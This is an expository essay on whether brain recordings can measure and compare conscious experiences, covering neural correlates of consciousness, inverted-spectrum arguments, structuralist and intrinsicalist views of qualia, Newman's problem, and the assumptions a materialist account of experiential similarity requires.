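# Measuring and comparing conscious experience through the brain, and what materialism must assume

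## What it would mean to measure and compare experience

Neuroscientists can record what happens in a brain while a person sees, hears or feels pain. Both neuroscientists and philosophers of mind ask whether such recordings could show how alike two conscious experiences are. Suppose Ann and Ben look at the same ripe tomato while a scanner records activity in both brains. Both say that the tomato is red, and their recordings are similar in some regions and different in others. A researcher could not tell from these recordings whether the tomato looks the same to Ann and Ben, because some differences in brain activity may go with a difference in how the tomato looks and others may not.

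### Experience and its felt qualities

How the tomato looks to Ann is part of her phenomenal experience. The usual explanation of that term comes from *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (Nagel, 1974), which held that an organism has conscious states if and only if there is something it is like, for the organism itself, to be that organism. The wording can mislead in a discussion of comparison. As Nagel warned in a footnote, "what it is like" means how things are for the subject, not what the experience resembles among our own. Ann's experience of the tomato has its character whether or not anyone compares it with Ben's.

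Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience qualia (singular "quale"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1997) applies the word to aspects of mental life that a person can notice by introspection, such as the feel of sandpaper or the look of bright purple. According to the same encyclopedia, C. S. Peirce introduced "quale" to philosophy in 1866, and some later writers tied it to sense data, the mental objects they supposed people perceive directly. The broader use does not assume that sense data exist, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and it leaves open whether qualia are private or non-physical.

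Qualia can be narrow or broad, so anyone comparing experiences has to specify which qualia they mean. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, call a quale narrow if introspection cannot break it down further, like the redness of red or the timbre of a flute. The experience of a face is broader, and the broadest quale is everything a person experiences at one moment. Ann's and Ben's experiences of redness might match while their total experiences differ a great deal, for example because Ben has a headache.

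### The neural correlate of an experience

On the side of the brain, researchers look for the neural correlate of consciousness, or NCC: the smallest set of brain events sufficient for a given conscious experience. The definition that most of the field has adopted comes from Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*. He defined an NCC as a minimal neural system N whose states map onto conscious states in such a way that, given certain background conditions C, N's being in a particular state is enough for the person to have the experience paired with it. (Polák and Marvan (2018), in *Neural Correlates of Consciousness Meet the Theory of Identity*, follow a later amendment on which the correlate is the activation of the system, since a system can sit idle.)

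Chalmers's definition requires sufficiency but not necessity, because two different systems in the brain might each be enough for pain. If so, a difference between Ann's recording and Ben's does not by itself show a difference in experience. The definition also requires the system to be minimal, because the state of the whole brain is trivially sufficient for whatever its owner experiences, and much of the brain has nothing to do with tomatoes. Much of the mismatch between two scans may lie in those irrelevant parts.

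Conditions C are needed because almost nobody expects a piece of visual cortex removed from the brain to see anything. Chalmers proposed that the correlation should hold in a normally functioning brain, including one that receives unusual inputs or limited electrical stimulation. He excluded brains with lesions because damage can change the brain's architecture and, with it, the location of the NCC. This restriction limits comparison across species, since a correlate established in human brains may not hold in a brain with a different layout.

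Chalmers also distinguished several things that a neural correlate might correlate with. One is being conscious at all. Another is the background state, such as being awake, dreaming or under hypnosis. A third is a particular content, such as a shade of red or a horizontal line. The question about Ann and Ben concerns content, since both are awake. Chalmers set a stricter standard for content than for the others, requiring what the neural system represents to match what the person experiences. He contrasted this with a list that pairs one arbitrary brain state with seeing horizontal lines and another with seeing vertical ones. Such a list might distinguish two experiences, but it would not show how much they differ. To estimate that, researchers need brain states that differ more when the experiences differ more.

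### From stimulus to report

Light from the tomato reaches Ann's retina, and activity spreads through her visual system. At some stage her brain enters a state sufficient for an experience of red. Further activity prepares an answer, and she says "red". Her answer is a report, meaning anything a person says or does to indicate what they experience, including ratings and button presses.

An outside observer can measure the light, record some of the brain activity and hear the report, but cannot observe the experience itself. *From detection to decision*, a paper about patients with disorders of consciousness, contrasts experience with blood pressure and blood glucose, which a clinician can measure directly. So an outside observer can test the links from stimulus to brain activity and from brain activity to report by ordinary experiment, but not the links from brain state to experience and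 from experience to report. Ann has access to her experience, but she does not perceive the brain state that goes with it. She could watch her own scan while looking at the tomato, and Chalmers allows that experiments on oneself may be a partial exception.

The usual way round the obstacle is an inference, which Chalmers (1998), in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, set out in steps. Science has no "consciousness meter", he observed, so researchers begin with a bridging principle that they have not tested and cannot test by experiment. His own candidate was that information is conscious when it is directly available for report and for the control of many kinds of behaviour, a property he called global availability. The argument then runs:

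1. Consciousness goes with global availability (bridging principle).
2. Global availability goes with neural process N (experimental finding).
3. Therefore consciousness goes with neural process N.

Only the second line comes from the laboratory. Chalmers thought it relatively safe to rely on verbal reports, and few people seriously doubt that a speaker who says "I see red now" is seeing something. But comparing experiences with a scanner depends on the bridging principle as well as the data, and a better scanner improves only the data.

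Finding the right stretch of brain activity is a further difficulty. The review *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2025) describes how attention, arousal and expectation before an experience differ between trials on which people see a stimulus and trials on which they miss it. Later activity, such as planning a report, differs too. Polák and Marvan give the example of C-fibres, nerve fibres that philosophers often cite as the seat of pain. C-fibre firing regularly precedes some pains, but the fibres run to the spinal cord and are not part of the brain areas where those pains arise. *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness* (Fink, Kob and Lyre, 2021) therefore distinguishes merely statistical correlates from "proper" ones, which have some deeper tie to the experience. The word "correlate" does not specify the tie; Francis Crick, who helped start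 the search for these correlates, chose it for its neutrality. Materialism, also called physicalism, is the view that experience is nothing over and above the physical.

The last link, from experience to report, can also be unreliable. Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, showed people a rapid stream of textures, one of which sometimes contained a faint square. Some blocks penalized misses with an unpleasant tone and a small loss of money, and others penalized false alarms in the same way. One group of 16 pressed a button when they saw the square. Another group of 26 rated their experience from 0 ("no experience") to 3 ("a clear experience") and were told to rate what they actually experienced. The penalties substantially shifted the criterion, which is how willing people were to say they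 had seen something. It moved from −0.30 to 0.73 for button presses and from −0.59 to 0.60 for ratings, where a higher number means more caution. Sensitivity, the ability to tell squares from no squares, rose only slightly, from 2.12 to 2.39 for button presses and from 1.29 to 1.59 for ratings.

The shift also appeared in the brain data. Fahrenfort and colleagues trained a computer classifier to detect the square from electrical activity at the scalp. The classifier did better under the cautious criterion when they sorted the trials into "seen" and "unseen", but not when they left the trials unsorted. According to signal detection theory, this happens because a more cautious observer moves the weakest "seen" trials into the "unseen" pile, where they are the strongest, which raises the average signal in both piles. A researcher could mistake this effect of caution for a difference in consciousness.

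Sandberg and Overgaard (2025), in *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’*, replied that the field has known the limits of subjective measures for decades and still finds them useful. The experiments also had no separate measure of experience, so the claim that experience stayed the same while the reports changed is an inference, though the small change in sensitivity makes it plausible. Reports have little room to shift in this way when someone sees a tomato in full view, but such shifts matter more when an experience is faint or when people have to say how strong it is.

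### Three comparisons and two quantities

Ann can compare two moments of her own experience. A researcher shows her the tomato, changes the lighting a little, and asks whether the colour looks the same. Her answer could be wrong, since it depends on her memory and on how strict she is about "same". But she has had both experiences and can compare them, so the researcher can test whether a measure of brain activity predicts when she will find two colours alike.

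Nobody can report how Ann's experience compares with Ben's, because nobody has had both. If they both call something "red", their agreement shows only that they apply the word to the same things. A brain scanner can't supply this comparison, because the evidence linking each person's brain states to their experiences comes only from that person. To apply a finding about Ann to Ben, the researcher has to assume that similar brain states go with similar experiences in different people.

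Comparisons between species also have to do without verbal reports. Experimenters have trained monkeys to press one bar for one image and another bar for a different one, and they treat the presses as reports. Chalmers notes that these presses count as evidence of consciousness only given a bridging principle, which has less support here than it does for human speech. Nagel chose the bat as his example because its sonar works unlike any human sense, so people have no reason to suppose that it feels like anything they can imagine. He wrote that the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth was also closed to him, and he placed other people and other species on a continuum, where understanding becomes more partial as the differences grow. In *Extrapolating other consciousnesses*, Negro and Mudrik call the reasoning needed to make inferences across such differences "analogical abduction",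 which means arguing from similarities to the best available explanation.

In all three cases, one might want to compare what the experience is like (red or orange, burning or throbbing) or how strong it is. Experiences can match in one respect and differ in the other. Two pains may have the same throbbing quality while one is much worse, and a loud note and a bright light may both be intense without feeling alike. People can rate strength with a number, which makes it look easier to compare, but if Ann and Ben both rate a pain at 7, we don't yet know whether they use the scale in the same way.

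Strength in this sense also differs from a subject's total amount of experience. In integrated information theory, which Hendren and colleagues defend, Φ measures this total. They hold that an experience of empty space could have the same Φ as one full of different contents, so two experiences with equal Φ may not be alike.

### Comparing experiences and comparing patterns

So far the question has been whether Ann's red is like Ben's, which compares their experiences directly. A relational question sounds similar but is much easier to study. Allen describes it in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. Researchers ask whether, for each person, green is closer to turquoise than to red, and so on through the whole range of colours, rather than comparing one person's experience of a tomato with another's.

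The set of all such distances within a domain is its similarity structure, also called its quality space or qualia structure. Colour is the standard example, but Fink and colleagues also point to smells (parmesan is closer to vomit than to mint) and musical chords. If distance on a diagram represents dissimilarity, the diagram is a map on which each experience has a location. The colour wheel, with red opposite green, is a rough map of this kind.

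Suppose Ann rates the difference between red and orange at 2, between orange and green at 6 and between red and green at 7. Ben, who has never seen through Ann's eyes, gives the same three numbers. In general, write d_A(x, y) for the distance between two of Ann's experiences and d_B for the distances between Ben's. Their structures match exactly if there is a one-to-one pairing f of her experiences with his such that

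d_A(x, y) = d_B(f(x), f(y))

for every pair x and y. Ten colours give 45 pairs to check. Real ratings never agree perfectly, so in practice researchers ask how close the match is.

The advantage is that each person judges only their own experiences. Reports cannot settle a comparison between two people, but they can address many comparisons within each person, and researchers can then compare the two people by calculating from the results. People find it easier to compare two experiences than to describe one, as Hendren and colleagues observe, and hardly anyone can say much about redness alone. Researchers can also use brain recordings to compute distances between patterns of activity within one brain and check whether they match that person's judgements. Even an animal without language could in principle supply a table of distances, if it can learn to respond to sameness and difference.

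Nagel thought that an objective description might capture the structural features of perception in terms that a being without the relevant sense could understand, though he thought it would leave something out. He dismissed loose comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet".

The relational method does not answer the direct question. Hendren and colleagues treat matching structures as necessary for two experiences to be the same, not as direct evidence that they are. Even the necessary condition must be applied with care, because Ben might see exactly as Ann does and still produce a different table if he avoids the ends of the rating scale. A perfect match would be enough only if there is nothing more to an experience of red than its place among the other colours. Philosophers have mostly debated this using imagined people whose colours have been swapped.

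## Arguments from swapped experiences, and whether similarity relations fix what an experience is like

John Locke described such a swap in his *Essay* of 1689. He imagined that a violet produces in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. Both men call violets blue and marigolds yellow because they learned the words from the same flowers, and they sort flowers equally well. Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference, since one man's mind cannot pass into another man's body. He doubted that people's ideas actually differ much but did not give his reasons. Nicolas Malebranche, writing about fifteen years earlier, thought that few people have exactly the same sensation of red, yellow or blue.

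Philosophers now often imagine a swap between experiences of red and green. When Ben looks at a ripe tomato, he has the kind of experience Ann has when she looks at a cucumber. He has called tomatoes "red" all his life, so he and Ann never disagree about what colour to call them. This is usually called an inverted spectrum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, the name can mislead, because neither the light nor the tomato changes colour.

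The logical positivists held that a claim has meaning only if someone could verify or falsify it, and they sometimes gave the inverted spectrum as an example of a claim that fails this test.

### From a swap in one person to a swap between two

Sydney Shoemaker replied in 1982 by starting from a swap that anyone could detect. He took it from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined a man complaining that everything red looks blue to him today and vice versa, so that glowing coal looks cold and the clear sky looks warm. If that makes sense, Shoemaker argued, so does Locke's case. With Ben in the leading role, the argument has four steps:

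1. Ben could wake up one morning to find that tomatoes look the way grass looked yesterday. He would say so, and everyone would know.
2. If that is possible, Ben could then relearn his colour words until he calls tomatoes "red" without hesitation, while still remembering that they used to look different.
3. If that is possible, he could also forget how things used to look. He would then behave like anyone else with amnesia.
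4. If a person can be in this condition for part of a life, someone could be in it from birth, and nothing in that person's behaviour would reveal it.

Critics such as Daniel Dennett have attacked the middle steps of the argument. After relearning, Ben uses colour words as spontaneously as before, but he seems to remember tomatoes looking different. He might reasonably wonder whether his experience has changed or only his memory. Once he loses that memory, nothing seems wrong to him. Perhaps nothing is wrong, because adapting to the change may have brought the old experiences back, a possibility that Shoemaker's steps do not rule out.

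Some philosophers also reject the last step. On what Shoemaker called the Frege-Schlick view, one person's experiences at different times can be alike or different, but it makes no sense to compare experiences between people. If so, there is no fact about whether Ann's red is like Ben's for a scanner to find. Defenders of this view have to explain how it can still be true that tomatoes look red to most people. They do so by denying that the quale Ann has when she looks at a tomato is the property of having something look red to her.

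Ned Block devised another case in 1990 to avoid the doubts about memory. Ann puts on lenses that invert colours and travels to Inverted Earth, where everything has the complementary colour of its counterpart on Earth and people use "red" to mean green. The lenses cancel the change, so the planet looks just like home to her. Block argued that after enough years there, Ann means by "red" what the locals mean, and her judgements about colours are correct. Her experiences of red things now have the same role in her life as her experiences of red things did on Earth, but they have the quality that green things used to give her.

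If Shoemaker's argument succeeds, Ann and Ben could match in every judgement and still differ in what they see. That would refute behaviourism, the view that the mental is just behaviour and dispositions to behave, but few people now hold it. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes, its effects and its interactions with other states. They can accept the conclusion, since two people who behave alike may work differently inside. A swap would refute functionalism only if Ann's and Ben's inner workings were also all the same, and materialism only if the two were physically alike.

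Block and Jerry Fodor, who introduced the term "inverted qualia" in 1972, argued for the swap with identical inner workings on the ground that it is conceptually coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the step from coherence to possibility. Nobody can work out by reflection alone that gold has the atomic number 79, so it is coherent to suppose that gold has some other number, but on the usual view it is impossible. And if coherence were enough, critics of functionalism would not need swapped colours. They could appeal to a "zombie", a being with the same inner workings as Ann and no experience at all. (Shoemaker disagreed on this point: he thought that inverted spectra are coherent and zombies are not.)

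The weaker conclusion, about behaviour, matters more for comparing Ann and Ben. If it is true, no amount of sorting, naming and rating could prove that they see alike. But if their experiences did differ, their brains might differ correspondingly, and Shoemaker's four steps give no reason to think otherwise. Some philosophers also count the biological similarity between people as evidence that their experiences are similar.

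### Why most swaps would show

An undetectable swap has to preserve every similarity between colours that people can notice. Bernard Harrison first raised this difficulty in 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia*, and C. L. Hardin and others developed it.

Colours differ in hue (red, green, bluish red), saturation (how vivid the hue is) and lightness. Suppose that Ben's colour experiences are Ann's rotated halfway round the hue circle, so that red is swapped with green and blue with yellow. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues. If a researcher showed Ann and Ben the most vivid colours they call "yellow" and "blue" and asked which was lighter, Ann would therefore choose the yellow and Ben the blue. People can also distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. Ben would experience the hues between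 blue and red as hues between yellow and green, so some bluish reds that Ann can tell apart would look the same to him.

In 1999 the vision scientist Stephen Palmer identified three swaps that avoid the trouble with vivid yellows. The first reverses only red and green. The second reverses blue and yellow and also black and white, so that a light yellow becomes a dark blue. The third does both at once. Even these swaps face further asymmetries. The uneven number of distinguishable hues would still make a swap of red and green detectable. Dark yellow is brown, which looks quite different from yellow, whereas dark blue is still blue. A pale bluish red is pink, whereas a pale greenish yellow looks much like a vivid one. The anthropologist MacLaury (1999), in *Asymmetry among Hering primaries thwarts the Inverted spectrum argument*, added that the purest examples of the six primary colours (red,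 green, yellow, blue, black and white) differ in lightness. A swap of either pair of hues would therefore be detectable when people chose the best example of each colour from a chart.

Hardin concluded from such facts that colours have enough asymmetries to bridge the "explanatory gap" between physical facts and the way things look. The philosopher Joseph Levine had argued that, because of this gap, nobody can explain why red looks as it does. Part of Hardin's evidence was that red seems warm and blue cool, which he thought might not be a learned association with temperature. Unwin, in *The Language of Colour*, objects that nobody understands terms like "warm" and "cool" well enough to rely on them, and that researchers first need to find the neurological basis of such associations.

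Shoemaker thought that the details of human colour vision did not matter much to the philosophical argument. Old films show us what it is like to see in black, white and grey, and he thought that someone's experience of those shades could be inverted, with black and white trading places, without changing the relations among them. Block made a similar reply using imaginary creatures whose colours are more regular than ours. He argued that functionalists can't be content with a theory that is true of human beings but false of those creatures. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon answered that every possible quality space is asymmetrical. If they are right, neither Shoemaker's example nor Block's is possible.

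Ann and Ben have human colour vision, so imaginary creatures do not help to decide how their experiences compare. If the argument from asymmetry succeeds, a wholesale swap between two people with normal colour vision would leave traces in their judgements, provided that both people's judgements follow their experiences in the same way. The traces might be extremely subtle, however, and a difference being detectable in principle does not mean that anyone knows whether it occurs.

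Smaller mismatches almost certainly occur. In 1968 Leo Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 people to find the green that is neither bluish nor yellowish. Their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres, and a light 15 nanometres away from a person's own pure green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person. So the light that looks pure green to Ann may well look bluish to Ben. Differences in the lens of the eye and in the pigments of the retina account for some of this variation. Unlike Locke's swap, these mismatches can be detected by asking people to pick out a pure green.

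### Eight hues on a circle

A small example shows how much symmetry matters. Eight hues lie at equal intervals round a circle, in the order red, orange, yellow, lime, green, turquoise, blue, purple. The distance between two hues is the number of steps between them by the shorter way round, so neighbours are 1 apart and opposites are 4 apart. Of the 28 pairs of hues, eight are at distance 1, eight at distance 2, eight at distance 3 and four at distance 4.

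Now erase the names and try to put them back using only the distances. Red can go in any of the eight places. Orange has to go next to red, on one side or the other. After that there is no more choice, because yellow has to be 2 steps from red and 1 from orange, which only one place allows, and the same holds for the rest. So there are

8 × 2 = 16

ways to restore the names without changing any distance, out of 40,320 ways to assign eight names to eight places. Red occupies each of the eight places in exactly two of the sixteen, so the distances give no clue to which hue is red.

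If Ann's hues formed a circle like this, Ben's experiences could be any of fifteen rearrangements of hers and his table of distances would still match hers exactly. Mathematicians call a relabelling that preserves every distance an automorphism. Lyre (2022) points out in *Neurophenomenal structuralism* that inverted spectrum cases require the colour space to have an automorphism other than the trivial one, which leaves every colour where it is.

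Uneven spacing can remove some or all of the alternative labellings. If the gaps between neighbours alternate between 40 and 50 degrees, eight of the sixteen relabellings still preserve every distance. Red can take any position, but its position then determines all the others. If we start instead with even gaps of 45 degrees and move only red, by 10 degrees towards orange, red is 35 degrees from orange and 55 from purple, while all other neighbours are still 45 degrees apart. Of the sixteen, only the original labelling then preserves every distance.

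With real ratings, the unevenness also has to be larger than the noise. If Ann's ratings vary by the equivalent of 20 degrees from day to day, a displacement of 10 degrees will hardly favour one labelling over the other fifteen. Even if we are certain that only one labelling fits, it shows only which of Ben's experiences has the same place among his colours that red has among Ann's. The two experiences could still differ, but only if an experience has some character beyond its place.

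### Relations or intrinsic qualities

Structuralists about experience hold that an experience is what it is solely through its relations to other experiences. The philosopher Austen Clark, whose work inspired much of the current discussion, wrote in 2000 that the best available definition of orange is something like a reddish yellow, equally similar to red and to yellow, and complementary to turquoise. He said it is an illusion that orange also has a quality of its own.

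Fink and colleagues argue for structuralism from the methods of psychophysics, the study of how experiences relate to stimuli and to the brain. Psychophysicists measure which experiences a person can tell apart and which ones match. In practice, they identify an experience by its location in the space these measurements define, and they have no instrument that identifies it any other way. Fink and colleagues expect the brain activity behind the experiences to have a corresponding structure. They are sympathetic to the idea that location is all there is to an experience, but they limit their argument to method. Lyre, one of the three authors, defends the stronger claim in his own paper.

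On the opposing view, an experience has its quality in itself, whatever else the person can experience. Fink and colleagues call people who hold this view intrinsicalists. Intrinsicalists can agree that each colour has a unique place in the colour space. Levine argued that this place may help us identify an experience but does not make it what it is. Philip Goff holds that people identify an experience's quality by grasping it directly through introspection.

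Intrinsicalists say that a person who only ever sees one colour would still know which colour it was. Fink and colleagues reply that such a person could not know which colour it was, or even that it was a colour. They also cite the philosopher David Papineau's point about the millions of colours that people can supposedly distinguish. People typically can't tell two very similar blues apart when they see them one after the other, but often can when they see them side by side. This suggests that people perceive differences between colours better than they perceive colours one at a time. But an intrinsicalist could explain the result just as well by saying that memory does not preserve fine shades. The dispute, however, is about what makes an experience the one it is, and the result only concerns what people can recognise.

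Lyre also argues that intrinsicalists struggle to explain why orange lies between red and yellow. For structuralists, lying between them is part of being orange. The argument has some force, though an intrinsicalist could compare colours to heights. A man's height may be between his two sisters' heights because of how tall each of the three is, but he would be just as tall without any sisters.

A perfectly even colour circle would be awkward for structuralists. In the example above, every hue has two others at distance 1, two at distance 2, two at distance 3 and one at distance 4. If the experiences consisted only of these distances, nothing about red would distinguish it from green. Structuralists therefore need either asymmetries, as much as critics of the inverted spectrum do, or relations that extend beyond colour. Van Gulick (1999), in *Out of sight but not out of mind*, proposed relations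 that extend beyond colour in reply to Palmer.

Lyre uses both resources against inverted spectra. He says that real human colour space is highly asymmetric, which rules out swaps in actual people. He concedes that the laws of nature allow a creature with a symmetrical colour space, but argues that no sense works in isolation. Dark objects, for example, absorb heat better than light ones, so someone with swapped colours would find that they no longer fitted what he learned through his other senses. Lyre admits that he can't rule out a man who describes orange as lying between red and yellow while experiencing some unsystematic jumble of colours. He considers this possibility excessive metaphysics and prefers a view that agrees better with the rest of science.

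Palmer accepted that two different sets of experiences could have exactly the same internal relations, in which case behaviour could never tell them apart. Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, argued that such a case is logically impossible because nobody can coherently specify one. If he is right, Ann and Ben can't differ in their colour experiences without differing in the relations among them, so a complete table of those relations would show whether they see alike. If an intrinsicalist is right, the table would show only whether their colours have the same arrangement. No similarity experiment can decide between these views, because both allow the same ratings.

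### Colour blindness and the spread of differences

A man with red–green colour blindness cannot distinguish some colours that Ann can. Fink and colleagues conclude from structuralism that he experiences every colour differently from her, which is surprising because he might seem to lack only a few of her experiences and share the rest. If each colour is defined by its relations to all the others, a large change in some of those relations affects every colour, so even the blue sky would look different to him.

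Lyre compares the whole set of experiences to an elastic web, in which a pull at one point can move everything else. In his example, people gradually lose the highest pitches as they age, so notes that sounded merely high to a woman when she was young sound very high to her when she is older. She does not notice the change, because no single note has altered by itself. Lyre extends this dependence in principle across all the senses, though he expects one sense to influence another only weakly in most cases.

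If structuralists are right about this, two people must rarely have exactly the same experience, because people differ in their retinas, in the size and wiring of their visual cortex and in where they place the pure hues. Fink and colleagues accept this result and recommend that researchers map the whole range of colours a person can experience before deciding which experience a given stimulus produces. But researchers could know that the colour-blind man's blue differs from Ann's without knowing by how much. Ann's colours outnumber his, so no one-to-one pairing matches all of hers with all of his, and a researcher has to choose some other way to compare the two colour spaces. The size of the difference will depend partly on that choice.

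Allen uses a related point to criticise recent claims, made in coverage of a study by Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Masafumi Oizumi and colleagues, that we all see the same colours. The study compared the structure of people's colour similarity judgements. Allen argues that even one difference changes relationships throughout the structure. So if Ann and Ben see red differently, they see every other colour differently too, even if their experiences have the same overall structure. For example, turning the circle of eight hues by one step moves every hue but keeps the distances between them the same.

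Fink and colleagues argue that a difference in structure implies a difference in every experience. Allen concludes that every experience could differ even when the structures match, which structuralists deny. He supports this conclusion with a comparison to large language models, which can estimate how similar colours are from the codes that computers use for them. The resulting structures can match those of people with normal colour vision, but it does not follow that the models see colours. This is a good objection to treating a match as proof of experience. It is weaker against a structuralist who already assumes that both parties are conscious and asks only whether their experiences are alike.

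### Newman's problem

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a more basic difficulty with claims about structure. Bertrand Russell had argued that perception lets us infer only the structure of the external world. Newman replied that any collection of things can have any structure, provided it contains the right number of them. So if we knew only that the world has a certain structure, we would know only how many things it contains.

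To prove this for Ben, we can pair each of eight smells he knows, such as mint and parmesan, with a different one of the eight hues, in any order. We then define the "distance" between two smells as the distance between their hues, which gives the smells exactly the structure of the hue circle. The same method works with eight pains or eight teaspoons, so we have learned nothing about smell. Lyre makes the point with the symbol ">". If we know only that it puts some objects in order, it could stand for "greater than", "older than" or "more jealous than".

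Kleiner (2024), in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, argues that Newman's problem threatens any claim that experience has a certain structure. A structure E = (C, R) consists of a set of elements C and a relation R among them. On the usual understanding, "the structure of conscious experience is E" is true if the members of C are qualities of experience and a relation R of the specified form exists among them. But given enough qualities, such a relation always exists, since anyone can define one. The claim therefore gives no information beyond the number of qualities. If Newman's problem has no solution, structuralism has almost no content, and a match between Ann's structure and Ben's would mean very little.

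With human beings, researchers can usually avoid Newman's problem by asking questions. When they ask Ann how similar two colours look, she understands the question, and the words "how similar they look" pick out one particular relation from all those that could be defined. A bat or a monkey can't answer such a question. For creatures without language, as Kleiner points out, a theorist can only specify the structure abstractly, so Newman's problem applies in full.

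Kleiner's main example is integrated information theory. The theory turns a mathematical description of a system in a given state into an elaborate structure that is supposed to specify what the system experiences. But it doesn't include a way to translate parts of this structure into felt qualities, which Chalmers has called the theory's Rosetta Stone problem. Kleiner argues that if Newman's problem applies, no such translation is possible, because one could define the required structure over any large enough set of experiences.

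Kleiner's solution is to count a structural claim about a relation R as true only if, besides R itself, something in the experience corresponds to R. When Ann sees two shades of red, she may also experience them as similar, and this felt similarity is a further quality that depends on the two shades. Very different relations would pass a test that required only that such a quality exist and connect the right number of elements, so Kleiner also requires the quality to follow R through every possible change in the experience. If R is the relation of being close in colour, the felt similarity must remain when the two reds change into two blues that are also close in colour, and disappear when they change into a red and a green.

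The invented distances between smells fail this test. The definition may make mint and parmesan neighbours, but Ben feels no closeness between them that comes and goes as the definition requires. So if Kleiner's solution works, claims about the structure of experience can be true or false for reasons other than how many items the structure contains. This would not show that structure is all there is to experience, and an intrinsicalist can accept the solution too.

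The solution has a limit that again concerns symmetry. Kleiner identifies a relation by the changes that leave it intact, so his method can't distinguish between relations that each permit no relabelling except the original one. He shows that no felt quality could correspond to such a relation under his definition, and he accepts this exclusion. But he allows for structures in which several relations remove the symmetry only in combination. This helps structuralists about colour, who rely on the lack of symmetry. The circle with one displaced hue can be described in this way. The relation "35 degrees apart" holds only between red and orange, so it permits many relabellings of the other hues. The relation "45 degrees apart" links the seven hues from orange to purple in a chain that looks the same from either end. Neither relation fixes every name alone, but the two together do, because the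 first shows which end of the chain is orange.

Following David Lewis, Chalmers solves Newman's problem differently, by counting only natural relations, which exclude artificial ones like the distance between smells. Kleiner objects that what counts as natural may change as science progresses, and that experiences do not come with mathematical relations already attached. William Seager and Godehard Brüntrup take the problem as a reason to think that experience has intrinsic qualities. Lyre appeals to relations in space and time that the senses carry over from the world into the brain, but he is concerned with how a brain can represent the world, while Kleiner is concerned with what a theorist can claim about experience.

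The difficulty with animals remains even if Kleiner is right. The distances researchers compute from a monkey's responses to sameness and difference reflect something the monkey can do, so they are not arbitrary. To treat those distances as the structure of its experience, researchers would also need evidence that a felt similarity stays or disappears as the distances predict. Ann can say whether two colours still look alike to her after a change, but with the monkey, researchers have only more responses of the kind they used to compute the distances.

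## What materialist accounts have to assume

If materialism is true, whatever makes Ann's experience of the tomato like or unlike Ben's is physical. But even with a very good scanner, a researcher would need five assumptions to infer from similar brain states that the two experiences are alike, and materialism by itself supplies only the first.

1. Supervenience: there can be no difference in experience without some physical difference.
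2. Location: the physical basis of an experience lies inside the brain.
3. Relevance: the researcher knows which physical property of the brain matters, and at what level of detail.
4. Similarity: similar brain states go with similar experiences.
5. Uniformity: the same mapping from brain states to experiences holds in every subject.

### Supervenience

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) introduces the idea with a forger who copies an El Greco painting molecule for molecule. The copy would sell for less, but it must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes, because nobody could change the arrangement without changing the molecules. Likewise, if experience supervenes on the physical, an exact physical copy of Ann in an exact copy of her surroundings would experience the tomato just as she does.

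The word "can" in the definition has a stronger and a weaker reading. A law of physics ties a metal's electrical conductivity to its thermal conductivity, so two metals can't differ in one without differing in the other. But the law might have been different, so one supervenes on the other only as a matter of natural law. Materialists make a stronger claim about experience, that the physical facts could not possibly have been the same while the experiences were different or absent. The weaker claim is that experience supervenes on the physical as a matter of natural law. Nearly everyone accepts this weaker claim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and even dualists can, though they think experience is something over and above the physical.

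Supervenience allows physical differences that make no mental difference. A washing machine and a paper bag are physically very different but mentally exactly alike, since neither has a mind. Supervenience implies that Ann and Ben would see the same thing if they were physically identical, but no two people are. So we can't infer from supervenience alone whether they see the same thing.

### Location

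A materialist can deny that the physical basis of a mental state lies wholly in the head. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. A man there could match his counterpart on Earth neuron for neuron, but the man on Earth would be thinking about H₂O and the man on Twin Earth about the other liquid. Because of such cases, philosophers have often defined materialism as the claim that two worlds that are physically alike throughout must be mentally alike throughout. This definition allows Ann's mental states to depend on her surroundings and history as well as her brain.

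The location assumption is about how things look and feel, rather than about thoughts, as in Putnam's example. Dreams support it, because people see colours in them with their eyes shut, so no coloured object has to be present at the time. But the brain's past contact with coloured objects may still matter. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*, Susan Hurley and Alva Noë go further and treat experience as a process that runs through the body and the environment. On their view, a scan of Ann's brain records only part of the basis of her experience.

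### Relevance

Even if the basis of Ann's experience lies inside her brain, the brain has too many physical properties for a researcher to compare them all. The masses of its neurons form a structure, for example, but Fink and colleagues point out that this structure doesn't matter for experience. More plausible candidates include neurons' firing rates, the timing of their spikes, rhythms shared by several regions, the brain's chemistry, and the role some activity plays in the wider system.

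A materialist account has to assume a level of detail for describing brain states. If a researcher describes a person's brain molecule by molecule, it is never in the same state twice, though the person may well have the same experience twice. If the description is only "the visual cortex is active", seeing red and seeing green count as the same state.

A 2026 dispute about artificial intelligence was about whether the property that matters for consciousness is biological or functional. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation is not sufficient for it. The Splintered Mind's *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* (2026) explains that such arguments require a property that is necessary for consciousness and that ordinary computers cannot have. Seth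 proposes autopoiesis, a system's continuous regeneration of its own material parts.

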